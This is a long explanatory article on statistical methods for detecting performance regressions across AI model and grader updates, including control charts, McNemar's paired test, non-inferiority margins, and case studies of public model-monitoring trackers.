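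Researchers who study medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep". In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under approval policies that didn't control the error rate. Two policies that did control it limited the decline and still approved most of the beneficial changes that would have passed without that control. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such sequential tests control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution over the whole period, a condition that a service whose users and questions change is unlikely to meet.

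Even with careful updates, small losses in the monitored score can get through repeatedly if a company adopts any update that isn't detectably worse and most updates aim at something else, such as speed or tone. Updates that improve the score may offset these losses, but the chart can't show whether they have.

Laboratories have seen the same effect. *Calibration*, a review of how medical laboratories calibrate their tests, describes a Norwegian study in which blood glucose results rose over more than seven years, both in people presumed healthy and in patients with diabetes. The rise came from differences between successive reagent batches, which the manufacturer had not corrected, and not from the patients' condition.

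### Which reference should stay fixed?

The easiest remedy is to keep the original mean as a long-term reference and compare every version with it. In the example, this would probably have revealed the decline by the third or fourth update. It works less well once the model has improved, because if the reference is 80% and the model reaches 84%, a fall back to 80% goes unnoticed. The team should therefore raise the reference after a lasting improvement and lower it only by a deliberate decision.

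Raising the baseline to the best average so far would be a mistake. If six versions are equally good, the highest of their four-pass averages will be about 0.6 points above their true level by luck. Later versions that are just as good would then seem to have regressed. The team should measure a new reference with fresh passes instead of reusing the score that made the version look good.

A fixed minimum serves a similar purpose. *Test Before You Deploy* gives the example of a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, always produce valid output in the JSON data format and commit no security violations. These thresholds stay the same when the model is updated, so small losses can't add up to a score below them without failing the check. However, a model that passes 99% of its database tests could drop to 96% and still meet the minimum, and the paper acknowledges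 that its thresholds came from intuition rather than a statistical calculation.

Another option is to keep an older version frozen and rerun it alongside the current one. This removes the need for a baseline mean, because two equally good versions should differ by zero on average. It can also cancel day-to-day variation. In the previous section's example, the passes and the days each contributed an SD of one point, so the average of four passes had an SD of 1.12 points and limits 3.4 points from the mean. If the day's conditions shift both versions' scores equally, the difference between their averages has an SD of √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.71 points, and the limits are 2.1 points from zero.

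The gain disappears if the two versions run on different hardware or respond differently to a busy server. If none of the variation cancels, the difference between their scores has an SD of 1.58 points, which is worse than not using the old version. The team can check whether the scores rise and fall together by plotting both over several days. Rerunning the old version also helps to find the cause of a drop. If both versions drop by three points in the same week, the cause is probably something they share, such as the serving system or the grader.

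The old version may not stay available. During the study for *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider reclassified Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off the researcher's access, after which all 12 test requests to it failed. A company that hosts its own model can avoid this problem, but one that uses a provider's model should store the old version's answers while it can. Stored answers can't show how current serving conditions would affect that version, however.

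A limit on cumulative loss turns either kind of reference into a decision rule. The company might decide that no series of updates may lower the score by more than two points in total. An update that lowers it by half a point then uses a quarter of the allowance, and somebody has to argue that the update is worth it.

The running total should always come from a direct comparison of the latest version with the reference, because adding up the measured change at each update also adds up the errors. If each comparison uses fresh passes of both versions and has an SD of 0.71 points, the sum of six has an SD of 1.7 points, nearly as large as the whole allowance. The SD of a direct comparison stays at 0.71 points, however many updates came between.

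Teams using these remedies still need a chart of the current version, because the long-term reference is poor at detecting a sudden one-point fault in a model that has improved since the reference was set. Most teams would do well to run both a short-term comparison, which restarts its mean after each update but keeps the SD, and a long-term comparison, whose reference isn't reset by updates.

### What do laboratories do when the reagent changes?

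According to *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change*, a new batch of reagent is generally accepted if the controls fall within two SDs of the old batch's target and patients' results with the two batches differ by less than 10%. If the target moves with each new batch, this rule has the weakness described above, because every batch could be a little higher than its predecessor and still pass.

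*A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a laboratory keeps the old baseline instead. It covered tests for hepatitis B, hepatitis C, syphilis and HIV on four analysers at a hospital in Chengdu. The analysers went through 88 changes of reagent batch in six months. By the study's measure, the control mean moved by more than one SD in 57 of these changes and by more than three SDs in 22. The largest shift was 7.7 SDs.

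With a baseline from 20 results and the 1_3s, 2_2s and R_4s rules, the median false rejection rate across the tests was 43%. The 2_2s rule was a frequent cause because it could trigger repeated alarms for the same shift after a batch change.

Wang and colleagues then reset the mean from the first 15 results of each new batch and used different rules for the two kinds of control. They kept 1_3s and 2_2s for positive controls, which contain the substance the test looks for. For negative controls, which don't contain it, they rejected a run only if the reading was too high. An unusually low reading on a negative sample would not lead to a wrong diagnosis.

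In the following six months, the median false rejection rate was 15% with the new scheme and 26% with the Westgard rules. The share of control series with a rate below 5% rose from 8% to 33%. The 15% rate is still far above the 1.2% that the t distribution gives for 15 baseline scores, so resetting the mean evidently didn't make these measurements behave like independent draws from one normal distribution.

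The study's methods section describes recalculating both the mean and the SD from the 15 new results, but its discussion recommends using a new mean with an SD based on the old batch's relative variation. The second approach is better if the spread hasn't changed, since it would lower the theoretical rate from 1.2% to about 0.4%.

The evidence that the scheme still catches errors is weak. In the first six months, the study counted a rejection as true only if a negative control came out positive or a positive one came out negative, so a large but harmless shift counted as a false alarm. To test detection, the researchers simulated 200 results close to the boundary between positive and negative, and all the schemes rejected every one. This shows that the schemes catch errors large enough to change a diagnosis, but it is little evidence of whether they catch smaller ones.

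A model's owner could borrow the idea of using different rules for different controls. For example, the owner may want an alarm on a set of ordinary questions only when accuracy falls, and on a set of dangerous requests only when the model refuses less often.

Control samples and patients' samples can react differently to the same change. In Chengdu the controls moved a long way while the patients' results apparently stayed sound. In the Nanjing creatinine case, the patients' results were badly wrong but the controls hardly moved. After a model update, evaluation scores may likewise exaggerate or hide the change that users experience, and resetting the baseline doesn't fix either problem.

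Chen and colleagues found the cause in Nanjing by swapping one component at a time. Switching only the second of the test's two reagents to the new batch made a negligible difference, so the first reagent had caused the problem. A team can also swap a model, its prompt and its grader one at a time, and the grader is the easiest of the three to isolate.

### What if the grader changes as well?

A new version of the grader can also shift the scores on the chart. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit of AI essay graders, twelve models each marked the same 977 Brazilian student essays three times on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The table gives the shift in scores between versions for each of the audit's five pairs of model versions.

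| Change of grader | Shift in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The shifts were not all in the same direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. All the graders ran on a single hosting platform, so the shifts may partly reflect changes in how the platform served them. This makes little difference to a company that rents its grader, because the scores on its chart would shift whether the model or the platform changed.

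Storing the model's answers makes it possible to separate the two causes. Suppose the old model's answers scored 80% with the old grader, and the new model's answers score 76% with the new grader. The team gives the old model's stored answers to the new grader, which marks them at 77%. The total change then splits into two parts:

- **Change in the grader:** 77 − 80 = −3 points, because the answers were the same.
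- **Change in the model:** 76 − 77 = −1 point, because the grader was the same.

Without the second marking, the team would have blamed the model for a four-point fall. A small sample is often enough to detect a change in the grader. In the essay audit, a paired test on 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of tests. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

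Measuring the grader's shift once and subtracting it from all later scores can fail, because the shift can depend on the quality of the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three openly available models as graders of research proposals. The new Qwen grader was mainly more lenient, by about 0.3 SDs. The new Gemma grader was harsher than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could fit both. If an update makes the monitored model's answers stronger, a shift like Gemma's will affect their scores differently from those of the old answers.

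The new Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same mark, although it still wrote a different and relevant explanation for each. Scores from such a grader hardly vary, so a control chart would look very stable even though the grader had lost most of its ability to detect a regression. A sudden drop in the spread of the marks should therefore trigger an alarm, just as a shift in their mean does.

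Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader on known examples, with about 200 calls, before relying on it. If its marks have collapsed onto one value, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently, the team should mark the old answers again. If only the average has moved, a correction is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but results from two later pairs of commercial models fitted the test.

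A provider may also change the grader without telling anyone. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes in a fixed set of "anchor" answers that people have already marked. Changes in the monitored model can't affect the grader's marks on the anchors, so a shift in those marks points to the grader. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five monitored items, Li's method detected a real change of grader version in all 60 simulated streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of text summaries. It never attributed this change to the monitored model, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the main monitor checked only for falling scores.

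In a more demanding test, Li told the grader to mark more strictly. The method identified the cause in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers, provided it waited for up to 300 more items before blaming the monitored model. Fifty anchors were too few in a test with an artificially harsher grader and one check for every 20 items, where the method wrongly blamed the monitored model in 48 of 60 streams. If both the model and the grader change, the method is designed to report the grader's change, so the team still has to re-mark stored answers to find out whether the model got worse.

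Li also tested the simpler practice of repeating an ordinary 5% significance test on the same anchors after every new mark. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. Anchors need a rule that accounts for repeated checking, as the main chart does.

A known change of grader is easier to recover from than a change of model. If the team has stored the answers from its last 20 baseline runs, the new grader can mark them in a day, which gives a new mean and SD based on 20 runs. After a model update, the team needs months of weekly checks to collect 20 new runs.

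## Does comparing two versions question by question work better?

Comparing question by question usually works better for judging a deliberate update. A paired test compares the two versions' answers to each question and estimates the noise from those same answers, so it needs no baseline of earlier runs. It can detect losses of less than a point with thousands of questions, but with a few hundred it misses most one-point falls, as a chart does.

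### McNemar's test

Suppose the evaluation in the opening example has 500 questions. The old version answered 400 correctly (80%) and the new version 390 (78%). A two-by-two table shows how those totals arose:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version correct** | 375 | 25 |
| **Old version wrong** | 15 | 85 |

Only the 40 flips (25 losses and 15 gains) are evidence of which version is better. Removing the 460 questions on which the versions agree would leave the gap of ten correct answers unchanged.

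If the update did not change accuracy, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The number of losses then behaves like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, and 25 or more heads come up 7.7% of the time. With b losses and c gains, the p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses.

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the original test in 1947. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version, which uses binomial probabilities instead of an approximation and tests only for a decline.

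The same drop from 80% to 78% would be much stronger evidence of a regression if the update had caused 12 losses and two gains. The p-value would then be 0.6%.

The standard error, which is the SD of the measured change, shows why. The change in score is (b − c)/n for n questions. With no true change, each flip moves the number of correct answers up or down by one at random, so

standard error = √(b + c)/n = √(f/n)

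where f is the share of questions that flip. This gives 1.3 points with 40 flips and 0.7 with 14. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.6 points in both cases.

### How small a loss has the test detected?

Kübler and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the method on models that engineers had made cheaper to run. They used six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They also tested four conditions that in theory should not make a model worse: repeating the same run, switching the serving software, using one GPU instead of eight, and using an older type of GPU. These conditions flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers, and the method flagged none of the four.

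The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and, in the last row, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The larger model answered only 20,282 questions because a parsing fault spoiled one benchmark.

| Change | Flips | Losses | Gains | Change in score (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same run repeated | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Older GPUs | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
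| 8-bit compression (FP8) | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 8-bit cache, larger model | 4.2% | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

FP8 compression and the 8-bit cache, which stores the model's working memory less precisely, flipped almost the same number of answers. Only the cache turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. An alarm set at 5% of answers flipped would have flagged both changes, while a rule that ignored score drops under two points would have passed both.

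The 0.79-point fall shows how much the choice of calculation matters:

- **Paired:** there were 2,283 flips, so the standard error is √2,283/25,282, or 0.19 points. The fall is 4.2 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about once in 59,000 comparisons.
- **Treated as independent:** the scores were 42.43% and 41.65%, so the standard error is √[(0.4243 × 0.5757 + 0.4165 × 0.5835)/25,282], or 0.44 points. The fall is only 1.8 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about once in 27 comparisons.

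The evidence for the 0.29-point fall is much weaker than the paper suggests. Kübler and colleagues combined the benchmarks in three ways: they pooled all the flips, looked for the benchmark with the most significant drop, and merged the benchmarks' p-values using Fisher's method. The resulting p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They flagged a model if any of the three was below 0.05, which could allow a false alarm rate of up to 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. To guarantee a rate of no more than 5%, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.017. They also tested 13 compressed models, so one p-value of 0.025 is not surprising.

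Using several tests helps when the damage is confined to one subject. Another compressed version of the smaller model lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21). But on one science benchmark it had 17 losses and four gains, and the test for the most significant drop gave p = 0.014.

### What does pairing add to a chart?

The contrast between 4.2 and 1.8 standard errors understates how sensitive a control chart can be, because a chart built on reruns of one fixed question set also avoids treating the scores as independent samples of questions. In this experiment, repeating the run flipped 331 answers, which implies that the score from a single pass has an SD of only about 0.05 points. A fall of 0.79 points would be about 15 SDs on a chart with that SD.

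The chart is so sensitive because it tests only whether the score on these particular questions has changed, and most updates change it a little. If an update flipped 8.7% of answers at random, as FP8 compression seems to have done, the change in score would have a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the score would cross the chart's lower limit about one time in five. Those alarms would reflect a real drop on the 25,282 questions, but they wouldn't show that the model had become worse, since another set of similar questions would be as likely to show a gain. McNemar's test accounts for this by treating the questions as a sample from a wider population.

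The difference shrinks when a model samples its answers at random. In the earlier example, where 100 of the 500 questions were coin tosses, two passes of the unchanged model disagree on 50 questions on average, a flip rate of 10%. The paired standard error is therefore √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, which is also the SD of the difference between two single passes with an SD of 1.0 point each. Using the same questions in every run has already removed the noise that pairing would remove. A chart with a well-established mean is more precise than the paired comparison because only the new score is noisy.

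Comparing question by question is faster in practice, because a paired test needs only one pass of each version, while a chart needs about 20 runs to establish its baseline. The comparison also shows which questions flipped, so someone can read them.

However, the test can't separate the effect of an update from the effect of the day it was measured, so the team should run both versions at the same time on the same system, alternating between them. Pairing also doesn't protect against a change in how answers are marked. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the score for the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

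### How many questions does a paired test need?

With 500 questions and 10% flips, a one-sided test at the 5% level gives an alarm when the measured fall reaches about 2.3 points. It detects a true one-point fall only 17% of the time. To detect a fall of δ with 80% probability, the test needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f/δ²

questions, where 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.842 sets the detection rate at 80%. For a one-point fall with 10% flips, this is 6.18 × 0.10/0.01², or about 6,200 questions.

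| Share of answers that flip | 0.5-point fall | 1-point fall | 2-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 770 |
| 10% | 24,700 | 6,200 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 49,500 | 12,400 | 3,100 |

A two-sided test, which also checks for improvements, needs about 7,800 questions in the same case. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the two-sided formula and warns against reading the detectable size as a significance threshold. With 500 questions and 10% of them flipping, the one-sided test detects a true fall of 3.5 points 80% of the time, but a measured fall of 2.3 points is enough to be significant.

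The more alike two versions are, the more pairing reduces the number of questions needed. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. For compressed models and their originals, which resemble each other more, Singh found that the ratio was typically 4.2.

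A team can also run fewer questions by dropping those that rarely flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with some randomness and used the results to cut a benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807. The smaller set contained 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 86% of those caused by the 4-bit version. This is risky because the dropped questions include those that the old version always answered correctly. Any flip on one of them is a new error, and users may care most about those errors.

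### A non-significant result does not show that nothing was lost

In the opening example, p was 7.7%, so a test at the 5% level would not flag the update. But the measured fall was two points, and the 90% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 0.1. The evaluation was too small to distinguish a harmless update from a damaging one. If a company treated "not significant" as "safe", it would approve more bad updates when it used fewer questions.

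Non-inferiority testing requires evidence that any loss is tolerably small. The team chooses a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and accepts the update only if the confidence interval excludes losses that large or larger. With a 90% interval, the team has a 5% chance of accepting an update whose true loss equals the margin. With a margin of three points, the company in the example would reject the update or collect more data, because its interval extends to a loss of 4.1 points.

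The team has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose one that the update meets. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement, instead of a round number. The allowable error from the laboratory comparison would be a suitable basis.

Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, compares a small model with a larger, heavily compressed one on 542 programming tasks. The small model solved 48 tasks that the larger one failed, and the reverse happened on 45. The two-sided p-value was 0.84, which by itself proves little. The 90% interval for the small model's advantage ran from −2.4 to +3.5 points, so it counted as non-inferior with a three-point margin. This mattered because the larger model used about twice as much energy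 per solved task. However, Patodiya chose the margin after seeing the data, which weakens the result. A moderately compressed version of the study's smallest model showed no significant loss after correction for multiple tests, but the data didn't show non-inferiority either.

Conversely, a large enough evaluation will detect differences too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the languages for four models, but all were 4.8 points or less, well within the study's ten-point margin.

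Singh's main criticism of Kübler and colleagues' approach is that detecting a loss and certifying its absence are different tasks. Of 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals, about 70% could neither show a difference nor certify equivalence within two points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression did negligible harm. None came with a margin stated in advance or the question-by-question answers behind it.

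The sample sizes in the table above also apply to non-inferiority tests if the two versions are truly equal. Showing that a loss is under one point when 10% of questions flip takes about 6,200 questions for an 80% chance of success. If the new version is truly half a point worse, it takes four times as many. Singh uses the same formula for two-sided equivalence, but that test must also rule out a gain larger than the margin, so it needs about 39% more questions for the same chance of success.

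A one-point margin against the previous version allows a loss of almost a point at every update, so the team still needs the long-term reference.

### Gains and losses hidden in the total

McNemar's test can miss a large change in behaviour because it checks only whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other. In one of Singh's comparisons, compression turned 34 of 198 answers from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. The score stayed the same and the test gave p = 1, although about a third of the answers had flipped. Of the 145 comparisons with exactly equal scores, 128 contained flips.

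In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six real updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points, but every update also broke some answers that had been correct. They found no single signal that predicted these regressions across tasks and models. When they sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, only one of three reported cases showed a clear net gain.

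Sheng and Lu used one answer per question, so some of their flips may come from numerical noise. Xu and Wu reduced this problem by asking three commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was still significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no such changes.

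| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Academic knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instruction following | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Academic knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
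| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instruction following | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The details can also explain a drop in score. When Xu and Wu tolerated small formatting errors, the 3.9-point drop in instruction following shrank to 0.04 points. Those errors would still be a problem for a company whose software reads the model's output, but staff reading it themselves might not notice them.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary workload because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many uncertain questions. They also collected answers from one model at a time over two weeks, so a change in the provider's servers could look like a difference between models.

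Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. These single answers showed no flip for 232 of the 457 reliable changes (51%) across all three possible updates. The totals were unreliable too. For instruction following, the single answers from GPT-5.5 and Sol contained 47 losses and 25 gains, a fall of 7.3 points instead of 3.9. In mathematics, they contained ten losses and six gains. McNemar's test gives p = 0.23 for those counts, so it would not have detected the 4.1-point fall.

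*Beyond the Mean* found a similar share with smaller models. It put 2,000 questions to two versions of Llama, ten times each, and compared the results with single answers at temperature zero. Of the 425 questions it classed as reliably changed, 179 (42%) showed no flip in the single answers. Of the 329 flips, 83 (25%) were on questions it classed as unchanged. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall but lost more physics questions than it gained.

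Two problems make the 42% figure less certain. The paper counted a change of two correct answers out of ten as reliable, but a question with a steady 50% success rate would change by that much by chance about half the time. The paper also gives two different totals for reliably changed Llama questions, 426 and 591. Xu and Wu's figures are better evidence that single answers miss about half of the real changes.

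### What do two to four repeats per question add?

Repeats reduce the noise from randomly sampled answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. With K repeats per version, the variance of the difference is the question variance plus 1/K of the answer variance. Wang found that answer noise is usually the larger part when models are compared in pairs, so repeats often help a lot. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, pairing alone reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing with extensive averaging to between 2 and 4.

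Two to four repeats give only part of that gain. The table shows the standard error as a share of its value with one answer per question.

| Question noise compared with answer noise (SDs) | 2 repeats | 3 repeats | 4 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth as large | 72% | 59% | 52% | 16% |
| Half as large | 77% | 68% | 63% | 45% |
| Equal | 87% | 82% | 79% | 71% |

Wang measured a ratio of about one sixth for two closely related versions of a coding model, and typically below one half for different models on a mathematics benchmark. With a ratio of one half, four repeats of the 500-question evaluation would reduce the standard error from 1.4 to 0.9 points. The smallest fall that the test detects 80% of the time would shrink from 3.5 to 2.2 points.

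If the team can get new questions, adding them is more efficient than repeating old ones. To detect a one-point fall by asking each question four times, the team would need about 2,500 questions, or 10,000 answers from each version, compared with 6,200 if every question were different. Repeats make sense when good questions are scarce, as they often are for a company's own tasks.

McNemar's test is invalid if the repeats are counted as separate questions. If a team runs the opening example four times at temperature zero and every answer stays the same, the 25 losses and 15 gains become 100 and 60. The p-value then drops from 7.7% to about 0.1%, although the team has learned nothing new about the update.

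Kübler and colleagues instead average the repeats for each question and subtract one version's average from the other's. They then randomly reverse the signs of these differences many times and count how often the average fall is at least as large as the one observed. In one test with 24 answers per question, the method did not flag a rerun of the same model but did flag a version that could handle only a quarter as much text and scored seven points lower.

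Four repeats are still too few to prove that a particular question has regressed. Even if the old version answered it correctly all four times and the new version failed all four, randomly shuffling the eight results would produce that split once in 70 tries on average, so a few such cases could arise by chance across hundreds of questions. These questions still make a short list that someone can read before the update goes out, and the answers may reveal a common cause, such as a broken output format.

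## What has monitoring of deployed models found?

Public monitoring of deployed models has found many suspicious swings in their scores, but few that are clearly larger than chance would produce. The best-documented regressions, at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, were discovered mainly through user complaints.

### A daily coding test with 50 tasks

Each day, MarginLab, an independent tester, runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab's tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the newest model. It therefore tests the whole product that customers use rather than the model alone.

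In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a baseline pass rate of 58%, a daily rate of 50%, and a rate of 54% over the past month's 655 attempts. MarginLab labelled the fall from 58% to 54% statistically significant.

The daily score was very noisy. If each of the 50 daily attempts independently has a 58% chance of success, the score has an SD of √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7 points. A score of 50% or lower then occurs by chance about one day in six. With three-SD limits, a day's score would have to fall below about 37% to trigger an alarm.

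The monthly figure is better evidence. With 655 attempts, its standard error is 1.9 points, so the four-point fall is about two standard errors. If the baseline is exactly right, there is a 4% chance of a change at least that large, in either direction, by luck.

But the baseline was also an estimate, as one commenter pointed out in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. Another asked why the series began on 8 January, since a lucky start would have made the baseline too high. If the 58% also came from 655 attempts, the fall would be only 1.5 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 14% of the time. MarginLab also tested daily, weekly and monthly results, and running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Over 30 days, a daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one.

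If MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks, however, the binomial formula overstates the noise. For some coding agents, the true rerun SD is only half what the formula gives. If that holds here, the fall would be about four standard errors, or three after allowing for an equally large baseline sample. MarginLab could check this with its own data, because about 13 results per task are enough to estimate the rerun noise task by task.

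The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, did have a fault that month. A member of the Claude Code team wrote in the same discussion that it had appeared on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January. The fault can hardly explain the whole monthly fall, because it affected at most three daily runs, or 150 attempts, and would have had to cut the pass rate by about 17 points on those days.

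*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds that the tracker later used to call a change significant. The table lists them next to three-SD limits for a 58% pass rate.

| Period | Attempts | SD of the pass rate (points) | Three-SD limits (points) | MarginLab's threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 7.0 | ±20.9 | ±13.8 |
| Week | 350 | 2.6 | ±7.9 | ±4.8 |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 1.3 | ±4.0 | ±2.3 |

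A 5% test should use 1.96 SDs, which gives 13.7, 5.2 and 2.6 points, so the thresholds for the two longer periods look slightly too narrow. With three-SD limits, four weeks of data would reveal a four-point fall only about half the time, even if the fall lasted all four weeks.

A co-creator of the original SWE-bench benchmark suggested in the discussion that MarginLab should use 300 tasks and average five or ten passes a day. Five passes would reduce the daily SD to 1.3 points or less, so a single day's check could detect a four-point fall. They would also require 1,500 attempts a day, 30 times the current 50. MarginLab's developer said those 50 cost $100 to $150 a day at normal prices, so 1,500 would cost at least $3,000.

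Adding tasks helps only if the tasks work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. MarginLab uses a curated subset, which may have a higher or lower share of broken tasks. If 30% of its tasks always failed, a ten-point drop on the working tasks would lower the total score by only seven points.

MarginLab also pauses detection for each new model, because the old baseline no longer applies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Spending a month collecting a baseline for Opus 4.6 would have taken up about half the time before Opus 4.7 came out.

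### Do GardenBench's daily swings exceed chance?

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a cipher and reading a transit map. They scheduled the tests for 2 a.m. each day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each test, and its answer had to match the expected text exactly. A full round for all the models cost less than $50.

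The paper reports 105 tests in one place and 102 in another, but the 11 suites in its table add up to 107. The calculations here use 107.

The paper concludes that performance "varies meaningfully day to day", but it does not compare the swings with chance variation. For a model that averages 73% on 107 tests, the binomial SD is 4.3 points. The SD across repeat runs of the same tests would be at most that, but even half of it would produce frequent swings of several points.

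The changes in ranking are no stronger as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and the two changed places several times. If each daily score has an SD of 4.3 points, the model with the lower average should score higher on about 43% of days. Halving the SD reduces this only to 37%. The comparison also rests on fewer scores, because five of the 16 models, including these two, were scheduled to run less often than daily.

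The scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro varied most. Neither model can process images, so their scores cover only the four text suites, which contain 35 tests. GardenBench averages the suites with equal weight, so a single answer affects the overall score much more when there are only four suites.

| | All 11 suites | Four text suites |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 107 | 35 |
| Effect of one changed answer in the five-question Self-Check suite | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
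| Effect of one changed answer in the 12-question Puzzles suite | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Approximate binomial SD | 4.3 points (at 73%) | 5.7 points (at 87%) to 6.5 points (at 82%) |

One changed answer in the Self-Check suite can therefore move a DeepSeek score by five points. The suite is a poor control material because it includes questions whose correct answers change, such as today's date.

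Some of the variation may also come from something other than answer quality. GardenBench counts a reply that takes more than five minutes as a failure, and Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of its tasks. A busy server could therefore lower that model's score without making its answers worse. Anthropic's models often added reasoning that the prompt had told them to leave out, and the benchmark marked those replies wrong even when the answer was right.

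In an earlier trial, from 20 to 28 July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and dropped slightly the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the score change and the alteration may be connected. However, we would expect a slight drop after the highest score in a few days even if the model had not changed.

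The paper reports no lasting rise or fall in any model during August. Its results therefore give little reason to think that anything other than chance caused the swings, although they can't rule out other causes. Running the whole set twice on the same day would be an easy test. If the two scores differ about as much as scores from consecutive days, the swings are rerun noise.

### A change far too large for chance

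Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a much larger change from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. With hundreds of questions, a fall of 33 points is far outside any reasonable control limit, but people disputed what it meant.

The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and accuracy on them fell from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a model could produce this result by changing its default answer. On a test of only primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can distinguish primes from other numbers.

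The 84% and 51% come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The 51% supports part of the objection, because a model would score about that by giving the same answer every time. But the March version scored much higher, so there was a real loss on this task. A chart of the original scores would have given a correct alarm but greatly exaggerated the loss of ability. A team can guard against this by plotting how often the model gives each answer alongside its accuracy.

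### How a fault in a small share of traffic disappears

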